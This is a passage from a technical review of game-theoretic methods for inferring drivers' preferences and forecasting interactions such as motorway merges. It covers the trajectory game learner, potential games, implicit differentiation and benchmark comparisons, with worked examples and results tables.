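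In a simulated encounter between a robot and a person, the robot scored −21.1 with BISIRL and −20.2 when both sides' true rewards were known. A method that assumed the two shared a reward scored −54.2, and one that learned from a fixed set of demonstrations scored −101.5. In a deception game, the method with fixed demonstrations gave the learner 13.1, compared with 5.0 when it used the true rewards. The higher score does not show that the method worked better, because a learner in a competitive game can get a high return when it has misunderstood its opponent. The evaluation pitted the learner against a model of its adversary, which played worse than the real adversary would have, scoring −22.2 instead of −18.9.

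Interaction could also help identify the expert's reward, because a learner that changes its behaviour can see how the expert responds to different partners. BISIRL makes little use of this, because each round fits the expert's reward only to the latest interactions. It also needs dozens of rounds with the same expert, and a car merging into traffic will not get that many with an unfamiliar driver.

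### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

Some methods described as preference learning start from a different kind of data. In the work of Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, the input is a set of paired joint trajectories, with a label for which of the two is better. The preferences belong to whoever supplies the labels, not to the agents in the trajectories. The probability that a judge prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is

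P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories. A trajectory whose total is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time.

Earlier methods fitted a reward network to such labels and then trained policies on it. O-MAPL instead fits a value function directly to the labels, relying, like MAMQL, on the fact that a value function implies a reward. It assumes that all agents share one reward and computes the team's value as a weighted sum of one value per agent. With a simple weighted sum, the fitting problem has no false optima in these values or in the weights. Each agent then imitates the actions in the data, giving more weight to those with a high value for the team.

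Bui and colleagues found no data sets of human comparisons for several agents, so they created labels either with a rule that prefers trajectories from better policies or by asking GPT-4o. On a StarCraft task with ten units on each side, teams trained with O-MAPL won 53.7 per cent of games with the rule's labels and 61.1 per cent with GPT-4o's. Teams trained by first learning a reward and then optimising for it won 40.6 and 52.5 per cent respectively. These win rates measure how well a team plays, so they don't show whether the implied reward matches anyone's preferences.

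Comparisons can cover situations that demonstrations leave out. A judge can rank a trajectory in which car A refuses to yield against one in which it yields, even if no recorded driver ever refused. But the ranking would reflect the judge's opinion of the refusal, and predicting how the driver of car B would respond still requires evidence about that driver.

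## A network that infers preferences and a game that turns them into predictions

Most of the methods above fit reward functions to a large set of demonstrations. Geiger and Straehle's model, the trajectory game learner (TGL), instead estimates preference parameters separately for each scene. It outputs a set of modes, such as car A going first or car B going first, each with a probability.

TGL has four main parts. The preference revelation net estimates the parameters. The equilibrium refinement net selects which manoeuvres to consider, and the game-solver layer computes a local Nash equilibrium for each. The equilibrium weighting net then assigns the probabilities.

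### Earlier game solvers inside networks

A game-solver layer is a stage of a neural network that takes preference parameters, computes an equilibrium and passes gradients back. In *What Game Are We Playing?*, Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018) built one for two-player zero-sum games in which each player picks from a finite list of actions.

They used the quantal response equilibrium of a zero-sum game because it avoids three problems with the Nash equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium often rules out actions that real players take. A game can also have several Nash equilibria, and it is unclear which one to train on. Finally, a tiny change in the payoffs can make the Nash equilibrium change abruptly, whereas gradient descent needs outputs that change smoothly.

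Ling and colleagues tested their layer on simulated players. In a security game, it used only the defender's choices to recover how much an attacker valued two targets. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, increasing the data from 2,000 to 5,000 observations clearly improved the predicted strategies but not the estimated payoffs.

In *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019) then criticised the logit rule. If a traveller likes a car, a red bus and a blue bus equally, the rule gives each a probability of one third. The colour of a bus shouldn't matter, so one would expect the car to get one half. Their new rule can group similar options, and it learns from data how rational the players are at each stage of the game. They also solved random games orders of magnitude faster.

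Neither version fits merging traffic, because drivers choose from a continuum of trajectories and both lose in a crash. Geiger and Straehle return to the Nash equilibrium, in its local form. They handle multiple equilibria and jumps by restricting the rewards and dividing the possible trajectories into regions.

### The preference revelation net

In the merging experiments, a driver's action is the whole sequence of the car's future positions. The driver's reward at each step is a sum of penalties for

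- being close to the next car in the same lane;
- being away from the centre of the lane;
- differing from a desired speed;
- moving sideways;
- accelerating or braking;
- running past the end of the lane.

The first penalty is θ_dist/(gap + ζ), where the small constant ζ keeps the penalty finite. The speed penalty is θ_vel(speed − v)², where v is the desired speed.

The preference revelation net is small, with two hidden layers of 16 and 24 units. It estimates the parameters specific to each driver, such as v, from the past joint trajectory. The weight on distance, θ_dist, is a single number learned in training and shared across all scenes.

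Geiger and Straehle got the best results when they applied the speed penalty only to the last six steps of the seven-second forecast, roughly the final second. Their "desired speed" parameter is therefore a speed to reach by the end of the forecast, and the model doesn't penalize a driver for departing from it earlier.

### Why one function can describe everyone's incentives

TGL assumes that each agent's reward at any moment has the form

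uⁱ(y) = u_com(y) + u_own,i(yⁱ) + u_oth,i(y⁻ⁱ).

The common term u_com depends on everyone's movements and is the same for all agents. For merging cars, it is the penalty for being close to each other. The own term depends only on agent i's movements, and the last term depends only on the movements of the others. Geiger and Straehle call a game with utilities of this form a common-coupled game.

Every common-coupled game is a potential game, a class that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1996. A potential game has one function ψ of the joint action that changes by the same amount as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. In a common-coupled game, ψ is the common term plus every agent's own term, added up over time. Suppose driver B changes course while driver A does not. The common term and B's own term appear in both B's reward and ψ, so they change both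 by the same amount. The other parts of B's reward and ψ depend only on A's action, so they stay the same.

A local maximum of the potential ψ is therefore a local Nash equilibrium. A computer can find one by maximizing this single function, instead of solving a separate problem for each driver, where each solution depends on the others.

A small example shows how this works. Two cars each choose one speed, a₁ and a₂, in metres per second. The potential is

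ψ = −(a₁ − v₁)² − (a₂ − v₂)² − k(a₁ − a₂ − d)².

The first two terms are the drivers' own preferences for speeds v₁ and v₂. The last is a shared preference for car 1 to be faster by d, so that a gap opens between them, and k is its weight. Let both desired speeds be 30, with d = 4 and k = 1. At the maximum, the slope of ψ is zero in both directions:

(a₁ − 30) + (a₁ − a₂ − 4) = 0,

(a₂ − 30) − (a₁ − a₂ − 4) = 0.

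The solution is a₁ ≈ 31.33 and a₂ ≈ 28.67. Each driver's speed differs from their desired speed by 1.33 m/s, and the gap between the two speeds is 2.67 m/s instead of 4. With d = −4, the two speeds swap, so car 2 is faster.

The potential counts the shared term once, although both drivers receive it, so it differs from the drivers' total reward. Maximising the total would give a speed difference of 3.2. The model therefore still describes self-interested drivers, even though it maximises a single function.

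The common term has to be the same for every agent. Diehl, Klosek and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control*, describe this as two agents caring equally about common social norms, and suggest representing an assertive driver by larger weights on the driver's own aims. With two drivers, this is less restrictive than it sounds, because multiplying all of a driver's weights by the same positive number doesn't change the driver's choices. A driver with weights of 1 on speed and 0.5 on distance makes the same choices as one with weights of 2 and 1, so one can rescale each driver's reward until the weights on distance agree. Rescaling doesn't help if one driver wants to close the gap and the other wants to widen it, as in a pursuit. It can also fail with three or more drivers if they care more about their distance from some neighbours than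 from others.

### The equilibrium refinement net

When either car may go first, the potential has more than one peak. Suppose the two drivers want their speeds to differ by 4 but don't mind who is faster, so that the last term of the example becomes −k(|a₁ − a₂| − 4)². Both solutions above are then peaks, at ψ ≈ −5.33. A valley separates them where the speeds are equal and ψ is at most −16. A solver that climbs from an arbitrary starting point will find only one of the peaks.

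Geiger and Straehle divide the joint actions into regions where ψ is strictly concave, meaning it curves downwards in every direction and has exactly one maximum. In the example, the regions are a₁ ≥ a₂ and a₁ ≤ a₂. On the motorway, two joint trajectories belong to the same region if they have each car in the same lane at every step and the cars in each lane in the same order. The order determines which car is ahead in each distance penalty, so the valley between the two orders falls on the border between regions.

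For two cars at a ramp, a region roughly corresponds to which car goes first and when the merge happens. A seven-second forecast with five steps per second has 35 possible merging times, and either car can go first, so there are about 70 regions. The number of local equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of agents, so solving every region soon becomes too slow.

The equilibrium refinement net uses the past joint trajectory to select a few likely regions. Game theorists usually discard implausible equilibria with handwritten rules, but this net learns from data which regions to keep. Each recording shows which region the drivers ended up in, so the net is trained as an ordinary classifier.

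The selection is discrete, so gradients cannot pass through it. For this reason, Geiger and Straehle call TGL "end-to-end trainable" but not "end-to-end differentiable". They train the net that makes the selection first, then hold it fixed while they train the rest. Their companion code, *trajectory games learning*, has a separate script for each stage.

### The game-solver layer

For each selected region, the layer finds the joint action g(θ) that maximises ψ, where θ stands for all the preference parameters. Standard algorithms do this reliably because ψ has only one peak in each region. Training also requires the derivative of g, which measures how the predicted movements change with the parameters.

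One could record every step of the solver and backpropagate through all of them. Geiger and Straehle instead use the implicit function theorem, which needs only the solution. At a maximum inside a region, the slope of ψ is zero:

∇ₐψ(θ, g(θ)) = 0.

If θ changes slightly, g(θ) moves so that the slope is zero again. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

Hₐψ · J_θ g(θ) + J_θ∇ₐψ = 0,

and therefore

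J_θ g(θ) = −(Hₐψ)⁻¹ J_θ∇ₐψ.

Hₐψ is the matrix of second derivatives of ψ with respect to the actions, and J_θ∇ₐψ describes how the first derivatives change with the parameters θ. The formula holds only at the solution, so the solver has to converge before training can use the formula.

In the two-car example, Hₐψ has −4 on its diagonal and 2 elsewhere. For the desired speeds, J_θ∇ₐψ has 2 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The formula gives

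∂a₁/∂v₁ = ∂a₂/∂v₂ = 2/3 and ∂a₁/∂v₂ = ∂a₂/∂v₁ = 1/3.

If driver 1 wants to go 0.3 m/s faster, the model predicts that car 1 speeds up by 0.2 and car 2 by 0.1.

Suppose the cars' recorded speeds were 32 and 28. TGL trains on the mean absolute error, and here each prediction is off by 0.67. A gradient step would raise v₁ and k and lower v₂. Each change alone would reduce the error, and the recording doesn't show which is right.

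The highest point of a region can also lie on its edge. Suppose the desired speeds are 20 and 40, k is 1, and the solver is working in the region where car 1 is at least as fast as car 2. The highest point there has both cars at 30. This is not an equilibrium of the game, since driver 1 would gain by slowing down, but the solver doesn't consider those slower speeds because they belong to the other region. The predicted speeds stay at 30 for any k up to 2.5, so k gets no training signal in that range.

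Geiger and Straehle expect such artificial equilibria to be rare, but warn that gradients at an edge often vanish. They derive a gradient for solutions that lie on exactly one edge. *Learning Rationality in Potential Games* (Clarke, Dragotto and colleagues, 2023) handles several edges at once when the potential is quadratic. Its algorithm finds which constraints the solution touches, keeps the solution on them and differentiates the remaining equations. The method estimates one set of parameters for a whole data set and doesn't use a network to infer preferences from past behaviour.

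### The equilibrium weighting net

The last network gives each remaining equilibrium a probability. In the general design, it can use the inferred preferences, the equilibria and the reward each driver would get in each one.

For the merging experiments, Geiger and Straehle combined refinement and weighting in one module. One small network, a conventional classifier, predicts which car goes first, and another predicts when the merge happens. Both predict directly from the past trajectory without using the inferred preferences, so the preferences determine only how the cars move, given the order and time of the merge.

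### Different preferences, same prediction

In the two-car example, drivers who both want to go at 30 and care about the speed difference end up at 31.33 and 28.67. Now set k = 0 and let the desired speeds be 31.33 and 28.67. These drivers ignore each other and do what they like, and the model predicts exactly the same speeds. In fact, for any k, the desired speeds

v₁ = a₁ + k(a₁ − a₂ − d) and v₂ = a₂ − k(a₁ − a₂ − d)

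reproduce any pair of observed speeds.

The two explanations predict different speeds for car 1 if driver 2's preferred speed changes. Suppose driver 2 wants to go at only 24. If k = 1 and driver 1 still wants 30, the model predicts that car 1 slows from 31.33 to 29.33, whereas if k = 0, car 1 stays at 31.33.

*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) states the general rule that an observed equilibrium cannot identify the true parameters unless parameters and equilibria correspond one to one. Even games with a unique equilibrium usually fail this condition.

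TGL uses the same weight on distance in every scene, but this alone doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the desired speeds can vary between scenes to compensate for a wrong weight. The preference revelation net must predict those speeds from the past, which limits how much they can compensate. If drivers really do adjust to each other, the right weight may make their desired speeds easier to predict. With only a couple of dozen scenes, though, the need to predict the speeds constrains the weight only weakly.

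Geiger and Straehle analyse identifiability for two pedestrians whose straight paths cross at right angles. Each walks at a constant speed aᵢ, prefers a speed vᵢ, and puts a weight wᵢ on the squared difference. Both also dislike coming close to each other. The recording gives only two speeds, which are not enough to recover all four parameters. Geiger and Straehle prove that if the weights are known, the preferred speeds are identifiable, provided the solution is not on the edge of a region.

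Their potential shows how much depends on the weights. Let sᵢ be walker i's starting distance from the crossing, and suppose that walker 1 is faster and arrives first. Setting the slopes to zero gives

v₁ = a₁ − s₂/(2w₁Q²) and v₂ = a₂ + s₁/(2w₂Q²), where Q = s₂a₁ − s₁a₂.

Walker 1 is hurrying and walker 2 is holding back, but the same recording can support opposite conclusions about who prefers to walk faster, depending on the weights. Suppose both start 5 metres away and walk at 1.6 and 1.2 m/s, so Q = 2. If both weights are 5, the desired speeds are about 1.48 and 1.33 m/s, so walker 1 prefers to walk faster. If both weights are 2.5, the desired speeds are 1.35 and 1.45 m/s, so walker 2 prefers to walk faster.

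### Forecasting merges on two motorways

Geiger and Straehle tested TGL on Highway Eagle Eye (HEE), a data set they published with the paper, and on highD, the German motorway data that Gruver and colleagues also used. HEE contains about 12,000 car trajectories from roughly four hours of drone recordings of a 600-metre stretch of road. They kept only scenes where one car merges, another is in the lane beside it, and all other cars are too far away to matter. This left 25 scenes from highD and 23 from HEE. The test therefore doesn't cover dense traffic, where drivers must account for several others at once.

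They used four-fold cross-validation, training on three quarters of the scenes and testing on the remaining quarter, about six scenes, in each of four rounds. They compared TGL with two end-to-end predictors, CS-LSTM, which pools information about neighbouring cars, and Multiple Futures Prediction (MFP), which uses attention. The table also includes TGL-D, a version of TGL in which the preference revelation net estimates how far each driver's desired speed differs from their past speed and keeps the difference within a sensible range. Errors are for the most likely mode, in metres, averaged over seven seconds.

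| Data set and measure | TGL | TGL-D | CS-LSTM | MFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD, mean absolute error | 3.6 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| highD, root mean squared error | 4.9 | 3.7 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| HEE, mean absolute error | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| HEE, root mean squared error | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 |

On highD, plain TGL did much better than both end-to-end predictors. On HEE, it did slightly worse than CS-LSTM on both measures and about as well as MFP. TGL-D had the lowest error in every row. Geiger and Straehle say the results suggest that the method is practical with little data, but that the small samples limit the significance of the results.

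It is unclear how much the game contributed to these results. TGL-D improved on TGL by tying desired speeds to past speeds, without changing the game. Geiger and Straehle did not report results for a version without the distance penalty (k = 0 in the two-car example) or for a simple rule such as constant speed. A model with sensible assumptions about speed and acceleration might do well on 25 scenes even if it treated each driver as alone on the road.

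The errors after one second also suggest that the game is only part of the explanation. On highD, CS-LSTM was off by 1.4 metres and MFP by 1.2, compared with 0.5 for TGL. Drivers have little time to react to each other in one second, so the end-to-end predictors probably struggled to learn even basic motion from so few scenes. On HEE, all three were off by 0.8 metres after one second.

### Correcting the inferred speeds by hand

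The preference revelation net often began to overfit to the training scenes before the parameters shared by all scenes had been properly learned. Geiger and Straehle had not fully solved this problem. Training was also slow because each update of the network required solving the games again.

They therefore built a third version, TGL-DP, which uses hand-written rules to keep the desired speeds within set ranges. Suppose the ramp car is going at 25 m/s and the motorway car at 30. If the model predicts that the ramp car will merge behind, the ramp car's desired speed must be between 25 and 30, up to 20 per cent above its current speed, and the motorway car's must be between 28.8 and 31.2, within about 4 per cent of its current speed. If the model predicts that the ramp car will merge in front, the motorway car's desired speed must be between 25 and 30.

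The table gives the mean absolute error in metres at different times into the forecast.

| Data set and time | TGL | TGL-D | TGL-DP | CS-LSTM | MFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD, 1 second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| highD, 3 seconds | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| highD, 5 seconds | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| highD, 7 seconds | 7.9 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 9.8 |
| HEE, 1 second | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
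| HEE, 3 seconds | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| HEE, 5 seconds | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| HEE, 7 seconds | 7.3 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

TGL-DP's errors at one to seven seconds average about 2.6 metres on highD and 3.1 on HEE, slightly lower than TGL-D's. Geiger and Straehle conclude from the improvement that the game itself can fit the recorded movements well if the preference estimates are good. They also present the rules as an example of how people can inspect the inferred preferences and add their own knowledge. Because the model has a parameter for desired speed, an engineer who knows that a driver at 30 m/s is unlikely to want to go 45 can add that as a rule.

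However, the rules make a driver's estimated preferences depend on the predicted outcome of the merge, and what a driver wants should not depend on who ends up in front. If the net estimates that the motorway driver wants to go at 26, the estimate stays at 26 when the model predicts that the ramp car will go first, and becomes 28.8 otherwise. A motorway driver who slows to let someone in may still want to go at 30, but TGL-DP can record the slowing as a lower desired speed. The two-car example has the same ambiguity, since a change in desired speeds can replace a reaction to the other driver.

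### An emergency stop

An inferred game can also help a machine decide what to do. Geiger and Straehle simulated a self-driving car on the motorway that develops a fault near the end of the ramp. It has to make an emergency stop without the merging car hitting it. They set the self-driving car's desired speed to zero and solved the partly learned game again.

The solver found two local equilibria. In one, the self-driving car stops and the other car merges in front of it, even though this means touching the end of the ramp. In the other, the self-driving car keeps moving slowly and the other car slows down and merges behind it. No car in the recordings brakes to a halt, so the model had to extrapolate. An end-to-end predictor usually has no desired-speed parameter to set to zero.

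Geiger and Straehle call this a toy scenario and judge the solutions sensible, but they had no recordings of drivers in such a situation to compare them with. The result also depends on the distance penalty. A model that explained the recorded merges by desired speeds alone, as with k = 0, would predict that the other driver ignores the stopping car. To be safe to use in an emergency, the game must therefore correctly separate what drivers want from how they react, as well as forecast ordinary merges accurately.

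The game also doesn't determine which of the two equilibria the other driver expects. A self-driving car that follows one while the human follows the other could cause a crash. The weighting net may help, but it learned its probabilities from ordinary merges.

### The restrictions that make the game solvable

Geiger and Straehle describe strict concavity within each region as a strong assumption. They prove that it holds for a straight road with parallel lanes and for their two pedestrians. Diehl and colleagues consider it too restrictive for general traffic and give curved lanes as an example. On a straight road, the centre of a lane is a fixed sideways position, so the penalty for leaving it is a simple squared distance. On a bend, the centre depends on how far along the road the car is, and the penalty can have several peaks. Geiger and Straehle suggest that the method may still work without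 concavity, but then nothing guarantees that the solver finds the only equilibrium in a region.

The trade-off is common to methods that train through a Nash equilibrium. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (2026) notes that earlier gradient-based methods generally had to assume a unique equilibrium and a monotone game. Monotonicity plays the role of concavity in games without a potential. Bemporad and Tatarenko (2026), in *Learning Parametric Monotone Games*, write the agents' costs in a form that makes the learned game monotone for all parameter values, so its equilibria are always efficient to compute. The learned game will therefore be monotone even if the real one is not.

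Exact potential games are still used for planning. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) makes several additional assumptions to turn its planning problem into an exact potential game. *PDO-Split* (2026) relaxes this requirement to cover games in which the shared part of the agents' incentives outweighs the competitive part. Its solver works on the original game and doesn't require a known potential function. Implicit differentiation doesn't require one either, and *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (2025) uses it to obtain gradients from a solver for open-loop Nash equilibria.

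## Game layers on larger driving data sets

Geiger and Straehle tested TGL on 48 merges, each involving two cars on a straight road. Diehl and colleagues kept its basic design but dropped the requirements that each region contain only one solution and that the solver reach a solution. These changes let them train on over 200,000 samples of motorway traffic, with four vehicles at a time and curved lanes.

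### A separate game for each mode

The model finds joint movements by lowering an energy, which is a cost and so plays the role of a potential with its sign reversed. Let uᵢ be vehicle i's plan, a sequence of accelerations and turn rates. The energy of a joint plan is

E(u) = Σᵢ Eᵢ(uᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Eᵢⱼ(uᵢ, uⱼ).

The term Eᵢ depends only on vehicle i's plan, and Eᵢⱼ penalises collisions between vehicles i and j. Each is half the square of a weighted combination of features. For motorway traffic, the features in Eᵢ are the final distance from a goal position, the distance from the lane, the difference from the speed limit, speed, acceleration, jerk, turn rate and turn acceleration.

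A plan that minimises E is an open-loop Nash equilibrium if both drivers in each pair have the same pairwise cost:

Cᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Cⱼᵢ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the states of the two vehicles. Diehl and colleagues list this symmetry among the limitations of their model.

The model makes a forecast in four steps:

1. A backbone network encodes the vehicles' past positions and, where available, the map.
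2. Smaller networks use this encoding to output goals, weights and a starting plan for every vehicle, separately for each mode.
3. A solver lowers the energies of all modes in parallel, beginning from the starting plans.
4. A last network assigns a probability to each resulting joint future.

In TGL, a scene has one game with several equilibria, and each equilibrium is a mode. In this model, each mode has its own goals and weights, and therefore its own game. To forecast that either car may go first, the model can give the drivers different preferences in the two cases. This makes varied forecasts easy to produce, but the model does not infer a single set of preferences for each driver.

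### Stopping before the equilibrium

TGL computes its gradients by implicit differentiation, which is valid only at an exact solution. Diehl and colleagues instead run a fixed number of solver steps and backpropagate through each one. In three of their four experiments, they used two steps, each 0.3 times the length the solver computed.

Two such steps usually end well short of the minimum. If the energy is quadratic, a full step reaches the minimum, so a step of 0.3 covers 30 per cent of the remaining distance and two steps leave 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent. The solver's damping shortens the steps further, so the forecast is at best about halfway between the network's starting plan and the equilibrium.

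This affects what the inferred preferences mean. Suppose the starting plan has a car driving at 28 m/s, but the recorded car drove at 30. Two steps end at 30 if the minimum lies at about 31.9, so training may favour preferences for a speed the driver never wanted. Training could equally move both the starting plan and the minimum to 30. In their simulated data, Diehl and colleagues found that adding steps moved the final forecasts closer to the truth and the starting plans slightly further away. The starting plan and the game thus both contribute to fitting the recordings, and the recordings don't determine how much each contributes.

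### Results on four data sets

The first data set contains 60,338 samples of a simulated robot and pedestrian avoiding each other. The second, exiD, has 290,735 samples from drone recordings of German motorway entries and exits. Each exiD sample has four vehicles, at least one of which changes lane. The third, from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, has 176,583 samples of pairs of interacting vehicles in American cities. The fourth has 2,959 samples of left turns in the CARLA driving simulator. The forecasts cover four seconds in the first two sets, eight in Waymo and six in CARLA.

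Diehl and colleagues attached their game layer to three backbones, V-LSTM, VIBES and HiVT-M. For comparison, they also trained each backbone to forecast the vehicles' controls directly, using the same loss on joint trajectories. The table gives two errors in metres for the best of the forecast joint futures, the average over time and the error at the last instant. The overlap rate measures how often vehicles overlap in the most likely forecast. Figures for Waymo and for the first two exiD rows are averages over three training runs.

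| Data set and backbone | Average error, no game | Average error, game | Final error, no game | Final error, game | Overlap rate, no game | Overlap rate, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and pedestrian, V-LSTM | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| exiD, V-LSTM | 1.08 | 0.99 | 2.67 | 2.38 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| exiD, VIBES | 1.01 | 1.00 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| exiD, HiVT-M | 1.04 | 1.03 | 2.57 | 2.48 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
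| Waymo, V-LSTM | 3.62 | 3.10 | 8.50 | 7.35 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| Waymo, VIBES | 3.53 | 3.03 | 8.37 | 7.26 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| CARLA, V-LSTM | 6.21 | 1.83 | 13.34 | 3.43 | – | – |

The clearest result on real traffic is on Waymo, where the game layer reduced average error by 14 per cent, far more than the variation between runs. A bigger network without the game layer still had a higher error. On exiD, the game layer helped the weakest backbone and made little difference to the other two. With VIBES, it raised the error for vehicles scored one at a time from 0.73 to 0.81 metres. The large improvement on CARLA comes from only 1,836 training samples, on which the plain network never learned to make reasonable forecasts. The robot and pedestrian data came from solving games, which suits a model with a game layer.

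Most of the improvement in joint forecasts on exiD came from changing the training loss. V-LSTM had an average joint error of 1.98 metres when trained to forecast each vehicle separately and 1.07 metres when trained on joint trajectories. Adding the game layer reduced the error to 0.99 metres. Many vehicles in exiD hardly change speed, so assuming constant velocity gives an error of only 1.16 metres. A version of TGL with the same backbone also scored 1.16 metres.

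Diehl and colleagues tested the parts of their model on exiD with the VIBES backbone. Starting the solver from zero controls instead of a learned plan raised the average error from 0.99 to 1.01. Removing the goal features raised it to 1.10. The same backbone without a game layer had an error of 1.01, so on this data set the game layer helped only when it had a rough estimate of where each driver was heading. No test removed the pairwise terms, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on exiD or Waymo came from modelling interaction.

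The layer hardly changed the overlap rates on the real recordings, which is surprising because its pairwise terms are meant to prevent collisions. Diehl and colleagues represented each vehicle by a circle and, on real traffic, checked for collisions only at every fifth time step. They suggest that better vehicle shapes and more frequent checks might help.

The solver also adds run time. With the V-LSTM backbone, a forecast for one exiD scene took 0.116 seconds, of which the solver took 0.111. The plain network took 0.002 seconds and TGL took 0.435. Extra modes add almost no time because they run in parallel, but extra vehicles slow the solver down. The number of vehicles is also fixed in advance.

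### Reading the weights

As evidence of interpretability, Diehl and colleagues plot the inferred weights for a few scenes. In a simulated left turn, the self-driving car's weight on reaching the speed limit is higher in the mode where it goes first. In a motorway scene, a blue car moves in ahead of a green one in only one of the two modes. In that mode, the green car brakes slightly and has a larger weight against high speed. One can compare the same weight between modes, but not with other weights.

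They suggest that such weights could be used to tell passengers what the car is about to do, help engineers find features that don't matter, or trigger an override if the car plans to speed up in a dangerous situation. They did not test any of these uses or report how closely the inferred weights matched the known ones in their simulated games.

The green car also shows a problem with treating the weights as preferences. Its driver presumably slows because of the blue car, yet the model assigns the driver a stronger dislike of speed. The pairwise term is zero unless the two vehicles' circles overlap, which for two five-metre cars on the motorway means their centres are less than five metres apart. TGL's distance penalty acts at any gap. When no circles overlap, the energy is a sum of each vehicle's own terms, and the solver plans for each vehicle as if it were alone. Any reaction to a more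 distant vehicle must then come from the goals, weights and starting plans, which the network computes from the whole scene.

### Games without preference parameters

*GameFormer* (Huang, Liu and Lv, 2023) is a large end-to-end predictor whose design is based on level-k reasoning, a theory from game theory of how people think about one another's choices. A level-0 agent ignores what others will do, a level-1 agent responds to level-0 agents, and so on.

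GameFormer uses a transformer, an attention-based network, with one stage for each level. The first stage forecasts several possible futures for each agent separately. Each later stage takes the previous stage's forecasts and revises each agent's movements in response to the others'. Training rewards closeness to the recording and, from level 1 upwards, penalises an agent for coming near any forecast position of another agent. The penalty is 1/(d + 1) at a distance of d metres and applies only within a set range. It is the same for all agents, and the model does not estimate individual drivers' preferences.

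In *NashFormer* (Lidard, So and colleagues, 2023), a transformer proposes trajectories and a game analysis influences its training. The aim is to cover distinct outcomes, because if one car yields in 95 per cent of similar encounters, a predictor limited to a few forecasts may produce only slight variations of yielding.

NashFormer learns how advantageous each action is for an agent, assuming that people choose better actions more often, as in maximum entropy IRL. For each proposed joint trajectory, it sums these advantages over all agents, then finds the proposals with higher totals than their neighbours. Lidard and colleagues treat these peaks as approximate local Nash equilibria, but the approximation is loose because an agent at a peak may still be able to gain at another's expense. An extra training loss encourages the forecasts to spread over the peaks, and at prediction time an optional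 filter drops forecasts that belong to a peak already covered.

With the extra loss, the forecasts covered an average of 2.07 equilibria per scene instead of 1.58, while the average error rose from 0.961 to 0.984 metres. The model's learned advantages define what counts as an equilibrium, so this measure favours the method. But the forecasts also varied more when measured by labels the model had not seen in training, such as which car yields. Using the filter without the loss reduced the error to 0.944 metres but did not increase the number of equilibria covered.

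### Standing on a public benchmark

In the Waymo interaction benchmark, models predict up to six joint futures of two road users over eight seconds. Lidard and colleagues compare several models on it, including Motion Transformer (MTR), a strong end-to-end predictor from 2022. Errors are in metres. The miss rate is the share of scenes in which no forecast comes close enough to the recording. Mean average precision also accounts for the forecasts' probabilities, and higher values are better.

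| Model | Scenes | Average error | Final error | Miss rate | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | test | 0.918 | 2.063 | 0.441 | 0.204 |
| GameFormer | test | 0.916 | 1.937 | 0.441 | 0.137 |
| MTR | validation | 0.913 | 2.054 | 0.437 | 0.199 |
| NashFormer without the game loss | validation | 0.961 | 2.198 | 0.508 | 0.192 |
| NashFormer with the game loss | validation | 0.978 | 2.238 | 0.495 | 0.182 |

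GameFormer matched MTR on average error and beat it on final error, but its precision was about a third lower, so its probabilities were less reliable in predicting which future would happen. NashFormer did slightly worse than MTR on every measure. Models with game-like reasoning were therefore competitive in 2023, at least at predicting positions, but these models have no preference parameters to inspect.

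It is less clear how explicit game layers compare with other predictors. Diehl and colleagues used only pairs of vehicles and made their own selection of Waymo scenes, so one can't compare their errors of about 3 metres with the figures above. They describe neural networks without a game as the state of the art on forecasting benchmarks. A model that kept up with MTR in 2023 may also be well behind the leaders of 2026.

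### One caution weight per driver

*Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches directly. The study covers two American junctions without traffic lights, with 2,769 recorded scenes at one and 1,938 at the other. A typical scene has three or four vehicles.

Their own model gives each driver a positive weight wᵢ on safety. Driver i's cost is its own term plus wᵢ times the pairwise terms, so the pairwise costs are no longer symmetric. Dividing each driver's cost by wᵢ restores the symmetry, as in the rescaling described earlier for TGL, and the potential becomes

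Φ = Σᵢ (own cost of i) / wᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ (pairwise cost of i and j).

The weight summarises a driver's caution in one number, but it doesn't let the model describe more kinds of drivers than giving each driver separate weights would.

The training method, deep fictitious play, starts from plans proposed by a network and improves one driver's plan at a time while holding the others fixed. If each improvement is exact, Φ never rises. Chen and colleagues prove that any plans the procedure settles on are a Nash equilibrium if each driver always has a single best response. A driver who could equally well pass in front of another car or behind it would break this condition. The trained network can also plan by itself, which saves time, but its plans are then not guaranteed to be an equilibrium.

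The table gives the models' average forecast errors, in metres over three seconds, when they were not given the drivers' destinations. It also gives the share of scenes with a collision, which Chen and colleagues define as two vehicles coming within 3 metres of each other.

| Method | Error, first junction | Within 3 m | Error, second junction | Within 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.84 | 0% | 0.77 | 0% |
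| Diehl and colleagues | 0.81 | 0% | 0.80 | 0% |
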